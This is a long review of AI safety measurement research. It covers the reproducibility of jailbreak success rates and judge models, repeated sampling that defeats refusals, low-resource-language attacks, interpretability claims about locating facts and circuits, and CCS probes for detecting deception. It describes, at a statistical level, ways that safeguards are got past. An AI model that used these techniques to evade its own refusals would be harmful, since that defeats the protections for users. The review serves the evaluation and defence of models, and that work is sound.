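They also ran four other judges, including HarmBench, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than a coin flip would. The title makes this sound worse than it is, because the subset leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But combining several judges did not solve the problem, and for some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong label.

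Other recent work finds similar disagreement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newly released judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that its judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated, and warns against treating any single judge's success rate as the truth. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models recognise violent content better than they recognise unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

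### Does a loose judge still show that a safeguard failed?

A model's failure to refuse arguably matters even if its answer isn't useful. Safety training is supposed to make a model refuse, and GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests in English but only 45% in Scots Gaelic. If its answers were vague because its Gaelic was poor, a later model with better Gaelic might give more detail. For some harms, accuracy hardly matters. Nguyen and colleagues note that harassment can do its damage simply by being written.

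This is a good defence of part of the 2023 paper. GPT-4 did engage with many requests in Scots Gaelic and Zulu that it refused in English, and a developer would want to know that. But the defence doesn't support the claim that the answers brought users closer to their goals, because that depends on whether the answers were useful.

The reply also doesn't justify counting every response without a refusal as a success. A model that translates a request back into English may not have recognised it as a request, in which case its safeguards were never tested. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, so counting non-refusals would give a success rate of more than 95%, whereas Yong and colleagues found 29% even with their generous definition. The reply can't explain the false alarms in *A Coin Flip for Safety* either. The labelers there counted a response as harmful if the model tried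 to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked, and they still rejected most of what the judge had flagged.

A separate label for unusable responses avoids much of this confusion. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares two judges that could mark a response as safe, unsafe or invalid. For a Llama 3 model answering in Swahili, GPT-4o marked 129 of 311 responses as unsafe and 94 as invalid. The attack success rate is therefore 41% if invalid responses count as failures and 72% if they count as successes. In English, only 9 of 314 responses were unsafe, so the safeguard was much weaker in Swahili by either measure. The second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar figures. Both judges found fewer unsafe responses in Javanese than in Italian, so a language's rarity alone does not explain the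 weakness.

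## Thirty published jailbreaks re-implemented

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether published jailbreak success rates can be reproduced when someone else builds the attack. They had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks and compared the results with the original figures. They presented the work at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in July 2026.

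### How the agents rebuilt the attacks

Three language models re-implemented each attack. One read the paper and wrote a detailed plan, a second turned the plan into a program, and a third checked the program against the plan and sent it back if anything was missing or different. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. For 22 attacks, the models could also read the original code to settle details the paper left open, though they did not run it. They built the other eight from the paper's text alone.

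Rebuilding an attack avoids the trouble of getting someone else's code to run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined code repositories for language model safety benchmarks and reports that only 39% ran without modification.

Fang and colleagues then tested each rebuilt attack with the same requests, target model and, where feasible, judge as the original paper. If a paper reported several results, they used the one for the newest GPT model in its main table. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, with gaps ranging from −16 to +20 points.

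That average is close to zero partly because overshoots and shortfalls cancel out. Ignoring the sign, the average gap was 5.7 points. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the success rates beside them, and recalculating from those rates gives 5.9.) Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published figure, and six missed it by more than ten. The plain-language summary of *Jailbreak Foundry* describes the results as "usually matching" the original ones, which seems fair. The rebuilt attacks did not fall well short on average, as they should have if jailbreak papers routinely reported lucky runs or invented numbers.

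### What pushed the figures towards agreement

One step in the procedure favoured agreement with the published results. If a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the published score, another AI agent looked for differences from the plan and the original code, and patched the program. The patched version replaced the first one only if it scored at least as high. Attacks that scored far above the published score were not checked in this way.

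Six attacks went through this repair, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the average across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points; without it, the rebuilt attacks would have averaged roughly 1.5 points below the published rates. The repair therefore had little effect on the overall average, but it reduced the number of large shortfalls from six to two.

A low score often comes from a programming mistake, so it is reasonable to look for one, but a high score can also mean that the program differs from the original. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest overshoot, of 20 points, partly to a rebuilt version that retried more persistently. A procedure that treated high and low scores the same way would have sent that version back too.

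The eight attacks built from text alone scored on average 4.5 points below their published rates, while the other 22 scored 2.0 points above. Fang and colleagues separately rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code. The published success rates for these five averaged 77.0%, and the agents reached 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. One attack dropped 49 points without the code. Some of the five had exceeded their published rates by unusually large margins, so the average difference may not be typical. Still, some papers evidently left out details their results depended on.

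Success rates also depended on which model planned the re-implementation. When Fang and colleagues swapped the planning model for another, one attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 46%. Without a planner, it was 94%. Someone who saw only the 46% result might well have accused the original paper of exaggerating.

Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two similar sets of harmful requests. Papers that use a standard test set are probably easier to reproduce than the rest. They also included only text attacks that need no access to the model's internals. The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, because some papers contributed two variants. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues mention a curated collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone.

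Half of the published rates were 90% or higher, and a program can match a very high rate even if it differs from the original in important ways. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand. All four passed, with minor discrepancies. The slides describe such checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof" for all 30 attacks.

Keeping each paper's own judge was the right choice for a reproduction, but it also preserves the judge's mistakes. If the original judge counted vague answers as successes, the rebuilt attack's success rate is inflated too. GPT-4o replaced the human judges originally used for three attacks.

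### One test for all thirty

Fang and colleagues also ran every attack on the same ten models, using requests from AdvBench and only GPT-4o as a judge. The attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% against GPT-4o. Against GPT-5.1, released in 2025, the average was 29.5%, and the success rates of individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

One attack had a published success rate of 94% against GPT-4o. The rebuilt version reproduced this fairly well, at 86%, but never succeeded against the newer GPT-5.1. Rankings also changed between models, with one family of attacks doing better than another against GPT-4 (71.5% to 45.0%) but worse against GPT-5.1 (26.8% to 50.9%).

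A low average attack success rate did not guarantee safety. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average was only 9.1%, and half of the attacks failed on every request, but one succeeded 82% of the time. A developer who tested the model with a handful of attacks could easily have missed that one.

This test is much fairer than comparing figures from 30 separate evaluations. But to stay faithful to the original papers, Fang and colleagues kept each attack's settings, including the number of attempts allowed. They point out that some attacks used far more computation per request than others. So even in the common test, two success rates may not measure the same thing.

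### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of jailbreaks fail for this reason. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which requests are of interest, and what the attacker may do. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate estimates its probability accurately, which they call measurement validity.

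They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Suppose researchers compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would accept this as evidence for the new drug, however many patients took part.

Their main example from the literature is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and selecting the most promising for the judge, while the 31% came from a single response per request.

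The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if each has the same independent chance p of success. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in 392 attempts. The 89% might come more from the number of attempts than from a better attack. These two figures are not enough to tell whether the established attack was just as good. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving both attacks 392 attempts.

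Because requests differ in difficulty, the average chance of success per attempt is a poor guide to how often repeated attempts succeed. For example, two models could each give a harmful answer 20% of the time when asked once. If the first always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80, asking 50 times still gets answers to only 20% of them. If the second has a 20% chance of answering any request on each attempt, asking 50 times gets answers to almost 100%.

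Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they re-ran part of the study behind the 89%. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily with temperature, because more requests moved from practically no chance of success to a small one. The single-response results partly contradict the original study's conclusion that some settings make models more vulnerable.

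In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled the spread of difficulty with a standard probability distribution and used 100 samples to predict success rates for 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They also found that some models that look robust in ordinary tests quickly become vulnerable as attempts accumulate.

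The second condition concerns the judge. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge accepts) × a + (share of failures the judge accepts) × (1 − a)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes for one model, but 76% and 16% for the other. Using one judge for every model, as in the common test of the 30 attacks, doesn't rule out such a difference.

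*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this diagnosis is qualitative and does not measure the resulting gap in the evidence. The objection is fair. The diagnosis shows that a comparison lacks support, but not that its conclusion is wrong. As Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, jailbreak testing can still prove that a weakness exists, since a single harmful answer is enough.

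### Asking again without an attack

If extra attempts explain much of an attack's success, repeating the original request should also work. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks. That comparison had reported a 31% success rate for Llama 2 7B when it received each request once, unaltered. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, the rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported rate of 88% (±4 points) on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

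The comparison is imperfect. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, although they expected the two to agree in most cases, and 2.0 is a very high temperature. Many of the 160 requests were also not really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. So part of the 83% comes from a model answering requests it had no reason to refuse. This also helped the jailbreaks, since they started from the same requests.

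Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. None of their three judges found a success with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, even the strictest judge found at least one success for half of the requests.

The best of many attempts is still a legitimate measure, because an attacker can easily ask again and a developer can learn from the result what a patient user could obtain. But when this measure is used, a jailbreak should have to beat the unaltered request with the same number of attempts. Most published baselines in the comparison above allowed the unaltered request only one attempt.

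The limit on responses can even change which attack looks best. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack beat a second by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but lost by 16% to 66% when each was allowed at most five responses. They had also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could make, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Researchers can also raise a success rate by trying several variants of an attack and publishing the best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how unrepresentative the best figure is:

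(best success rate − average success rate) ÷ best success rate

If the best variant succeeds 90% of the time and the average is 30%, the result is 0.67. If all variants do equally well, it is 0.

Another option is to measure the attacker's effort directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably. A dollar cost at least reflects how persistent an attacker has to be.

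### How much a rate changes from run to run

Repeating an attack with the same model, requests and judge can give a different success rate, because several steps involve chance. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) ran six combinations of model and scenario three times each. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1.

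*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports more stable results. Across three runs of the same 60 test cases, the overall success rate changed little. In 27 of 30 categories, the number of successes varied by at most one, but the categories average only two cases each, so the number could not vary much.

The requests that succeed can also change between runs even when the total is stable. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports an average agreement of 0.62 across three runs of the same attack against the same undefended model, where 1 means that two runs succeeded on exactly the same requests and 0 means no association. When the judge assessed identical responses again, agreement was 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack.

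The judge can affect measured success rates more than that. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, tested four attacks on open models and found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack's success rate was 32% at a judge temperature of 1.0 and 86% at zero.

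Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates. Their results don't quite establish this, because a unanimity rule can only lower the rate. A judge that recognises a real success 95% of the time would give ten correct verdicts in a row only about 60% of the time, so the rule would reject about 40% of real successes. The drop does show that many verdicts were unstable. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which is strongest. Some of the variation between runs is probably due to the test's small size, since one changed result out of ten requests moves the rate by ten points.

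Refusals of individual requests are unstable too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that an average of 7.8% flipped between runs at a temperature of zero and 19.4% at 1.0. A test with one response per request misclassified 7.6% of the requests. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical output from a commercial model. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeatedly asked two Claude models the same harmless questions at that setting, the responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

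Variation of this size makes the gaps in *Jailbreak Foundry* hard to interpret. If a success rate has a standard deviation of five points between runs, two faithful runs of the same attack will differ by about 5.6 points on average, which is almost exactly the average gap that Fang and colleagues found. Many of the smaller gaps could therefore be noise. The 20-point overshoot is less likely to be noise, but checking would take several runs of both the original and the rebuilt version.

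## Locating facts and circuits inside a model

Claims about which part of a model does what are harder to check than claims about jailbreaks, where anyone can read the response and argue about whether it is harmful. Nobody knows in advance what each part of a model does. One of the best-known such claims is that language models store facts in particular layers, where engineers can find and change them.

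### How causal tracing located facts

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a small network called an MLP works on each word separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which of these parts recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The third run uses the same noise, but the researchers put back one recorded activation, at one word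 and one layer, and see how much of the answer returns:

indirect effect = P(correct answer with noise and one activation restored) − P(correct answer with noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL assigned to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

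Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject. They tested this with an editing method, ROME, which treats a weight matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table. ROME computes a key k for the subject and a value v for the new fact, then changes W so that W′k = v, while affecting other entries as little as possible. Such an edit can make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked best at the last part of the subject's name and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

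### Does the location predict where editing works?

That comparison averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, for 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, the largest tracing effects were well outside the layers that people usually edit. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work better when tracing places the fact in the edited layer.

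They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

rewrite score = (P(new answer after edit) − P(new answer before)) ÷ (1 − P(new answer before))

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was close to zero in most layers, and it was −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

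These figures are weaker evidence than they look. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Almost every edit outside the last layer therefore succeeded, which left little variation in success for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failures in the last layer.

But Hase and colleagues also ran tests in which scores could vary more. One measured whether an edit carried over to reworded prompts. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to only 30.3%. They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance in rewrite scores, even in a task designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. The result was the same for the 74 facts that tracing placed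 in only a few layers.

So successful editing does not confirm that the edited layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues still think tracing is useful for showing where a model carries information about a fact, but they treat where to intervene as a separate question. They say tracing revealed the importance of the last part of the subject's name, where ROME does work better on average. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, so successful edits across the middle layers are expected, but those in layers 1 and 25 are harder to explain.

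### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation, which came out of a problem with activation patching. Researchers often suspect that a piece of information occupies only one direction within a component's activations. They therefore patch just that direction. If a and b are the activations on two inputs and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b gives

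patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

To see what can go wrong, suppose a component outputs two numbers, which are (1, 0) when the first of two names in a sentence is the right answer and (−1, 0) when the second is. The first number tracks the order of the names, but no later part of the model uses it. Changing the second number would change the answer, but it is always 0. The component therefore plays no part in the task, and replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) does not change the answer.

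Now suppose we patch only along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). The two activations have components of 0.71 and −0.71 along it, a difference of 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 × v = (1, 1). The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number has changed for the first time, and because later layers respond to it, the model's answer changes. A researcher who saw only the changed answer would think the model uses the diagonal to determine which name comes first.

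Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving some milk to somebody, the next word should be "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which optimises for a direction whose patch changes the answer as intended. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100% means that the average preference reversed, and a negative figure means that it became stronger.

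| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, minus the part with no route to the answer | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP behaves like the two-number example, since the direction has an effect but the whole layer doesn't. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, so the search method can also find real structure. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. So such a direction can have an effect without reflecting anything the MLP has learned.

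They then showed that, in a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does almost the same thing as an intervention along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction with no route to the output, the effect almost disappeared. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway through a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' results.

### The reply

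Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended distributed alignment search, a method some of them had developed. They re-ran the name task and got similar results, so the dispute is about what the results mean. Patching the MLP direction switched the model to the wrong name about 4% of the time (4.2% in the original), and patching the residual stream direction did so about 70% of the time (74.8% in the original).

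Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, not as an illusion. They point out that a patch can halve a model's preference without changing its answer, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so one that consistently shifts the preference halfway matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The preference here was much stronger than in Wu and colleagues' example. The model typically favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction on a logarithmic scale leaves roughly 6 to 1, which is a large effect even though it rarely changes the answer.

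In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the one that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues took its direction, (0, 0, 1), and removed the part that cannot affect the output, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from x = 5 into x = 1 along this remainder, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, so the supposedly genuine direction had lost 80% of its effect.

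This argument is flawed because the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder has a length of only about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, the remainder moves the output to 5, so nothing is lost. The claim in the reply's footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger is therefore incorrect. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because the output is a single number and every direction that can affect it leaves the same remainder. The test can't separate good directions from bad ones here, which supports the reply's broader complaint for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the toy network.

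Another objection is that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. This is a fair criticism, because such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. It doesn't apply to the name task, where they tested on new names and sentence templates.

Researchers still dispute whether a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text belongs to the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues consider such pathways real facts about the network. In their view, the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, which a patch would separate. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, and admit that nobody has a good definition of the true explanation. But they find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and their result with random weights makes the cancelling signals look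 more like a by-product of linear algebra than something the model learned.

The disagreement has little practical consequence for the name task, because Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the illusion paper. How often the problem occurs in other tasks is still unknown.

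### Re-running "Competition of Mechanisms"

Few interpretability papers have had a formal reproduction. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) had one, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. The original paper studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". According to the original paper, a few attention heads largely determine which answer it gives. Two of these heads, in GPT-2 Small, suppress the word they attend to. When the researchers made them attend five times as strongly to the false answer, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%.

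Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings on both original models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. They also found an error in the data: the original paper said that its prompts included only facts the model could recall, but GPT-2 Small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly. With a corrected set, the same intervention raised factual answers from 5% to 46%, so the error had not created the effect. However, neither team's results for Pythia support the claim that factual information is located at the subject's position.

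On Llama 3.1 8B, the team found no comparable group of heads. Switching off one head or strengthening two others raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Model size probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Pythia 6.9B is nearly as large. The team could not tell whether Llama spreads the computation over more heads or whether their method, which reads predictions from intermediate layers, misses the important ones.

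The prompt's wording also mattered in GPT-2 Small:

| Prompt | Factual answers, unmodified model | Factual answers, two heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", then the sentence repeated | 5% | 46% |
| "Review", then the sentence repeated | 2% | 31% |
| "Validate", then the sentence repeated | 6% | 50% |
| "Redefine", then a question ("What company developed iPhone?") | 50% | 94% |

Asking a question worked about as well as changing the heads, which suggests that repeating the sentence in the original prompts had encouraged copying. The 94% figure leaves out more than 1,300 prompts to which the modified model gave neither answer. Counting all 4,329 prompts, the figure is 64%.

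The most damaging problem was the choice of facts. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many named the answer in the question, as with "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". This probably explains why factual information seemed to be stored at the subject's position. Strengthening the two heads made the model give mostly factual answers only for vehicles, computers and internet companies. For every other topic, it still mostly copied the false answer.

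### When circuits carry over, and when the model does not use them

Other findings generalise better. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of components and connections that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. To test faithfulness, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with ones from an input that calls for a different answer, and checked that the model kept at least 80% of its original performance.

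On the name task, the one analysed most closely, the models reached the answer in much the same way across sizes and during training, even when different heads took over the individual steps. This fits Trott's finding that the timing of certain heads generalises better than their position. It also suggests that circuit claims are more likely to survive if they describe the steps without implying that the same heads will perform them elsewhere. But the evidence comes from four simple tasks, chosen partly because small models can do them, and from a single model family, so it does not show that a circuit would carry over from Pythia to Llama.

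A circuit can also perform a task well without being the one the model uses. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained models with very few nonzero weights, then removed components until only a small, readable circuit for a task was left. A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work in 2026 and also found that the circuits were readable and usually smaller than those from ordinary models.

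The researcher then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this correctly over 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten components. Since training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, pruning had evidently assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

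Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun depends on the first. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by producing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model did not rely on this shortcut: when both names had the same gender, it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and the resulting circuits behaved very differently on these same-gender sentences. Many gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero.

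These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not against training models with few weights. They may also overstate the problem with the original version, because Gao and colleagues set removed components to their average values, while the researcher set them to zero. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. The circuits of Tigges and colleagues are probably less prone to this failure. Their method scores each connection separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it is less likely to select combinations that happen to give the right answer.

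### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

Each of these problems involves an assumption that an experiment needs to show a cause. For patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not open a pathway the model normally leaves unused. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten well-known interpretability papers state such assumptions, assessing each paper on four dimensions.

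| Dimension | Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Claim in the abstract | Does it claim a cause, and name the basis for the claim? | 2 claim a cause without a basis, 8 only imply one |
| B. Assumptions in the main text | Does the paper state what must be true for the claim to follow? | None has a dedicated section, 6 discuss some assumptions, 4 state none |
| C. Falsifiability | Does it test whether an assumption could be wrong? | None has a full test, 3 check how sensitive the results are, 7 do neither |
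| D. Substitution | Does it treat a good score, such as faithfulness, as proof of the cause? | 5 do, 3 partly do, 2 do not |

The last dimension is the most informative, because a high score can coexist with a wrong explanation, as the pruned circuits show. The illusion paper by Makelov and colleagues is one of the two papers that avoid this mistake. The absence of a dedicated section on assumptions is less informative, because such sections are a convention in economics and a paper can discuss its assumptions well without one.

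Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and a single coder assessed them all, so the counts do not estimate how common these omissions are. In a larger check, two people independently coded 30 papers. They agreed only modestly on dimension D (kappa 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less on dimension B (0.26). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a good score as proof. They also report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could not have shown one.

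## Probes said to detect truth or deception

Patching experiments test what a component does, whereas a probe only reads what the activations contain. Still, if a probe could detect whether a model internally treats a statement as true, developers could compare the probe's reading with the model's answer and catch lies. But training a probe normally requires labelled examples, and people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

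### Training a probe on consistency alone

CCS takes a yes-no question and writes it out with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. The probe turns the model's activations on each version into a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", which is supposed to be the probability that this version is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

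loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy that term perfectly, so the second term penalises indecision. For the question about cats, four possible probes would do as follows:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Probe's answer |
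|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

A probe that is always right has the same loss as one that is always wrong, so training can produce either. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever reading of its output gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. They also subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the activation for each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe would not simply detect which word came last.

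Six models were tested on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The averages below exclude one model that had already been trained on most of the questions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, with a correction for its bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| Direction in which the contrast pairs differ most (top principal component) | 70.1% |
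| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

CCS also seemed robust to false answers in the prompt. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The paper also states that CCS had not been tested on a model that was actively lying, because Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable test.

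### Other features also satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss does not single out truth. For any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives a loss of 0, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. The property could equally be whether the correct answer is "Yes" or whether the question has an odd number of words.

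The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also ran experiments. In one, they appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many training runs the probe instead distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy. It could do this with a low loss, for instance by giving a high number both to "positive" followed by "Shed" and to "negative" followed by "Banana".

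Real data is unlikely to contain anything so crude. A more natural prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each one. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt's examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt never gave her answer to the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies but did well on everything else. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer.

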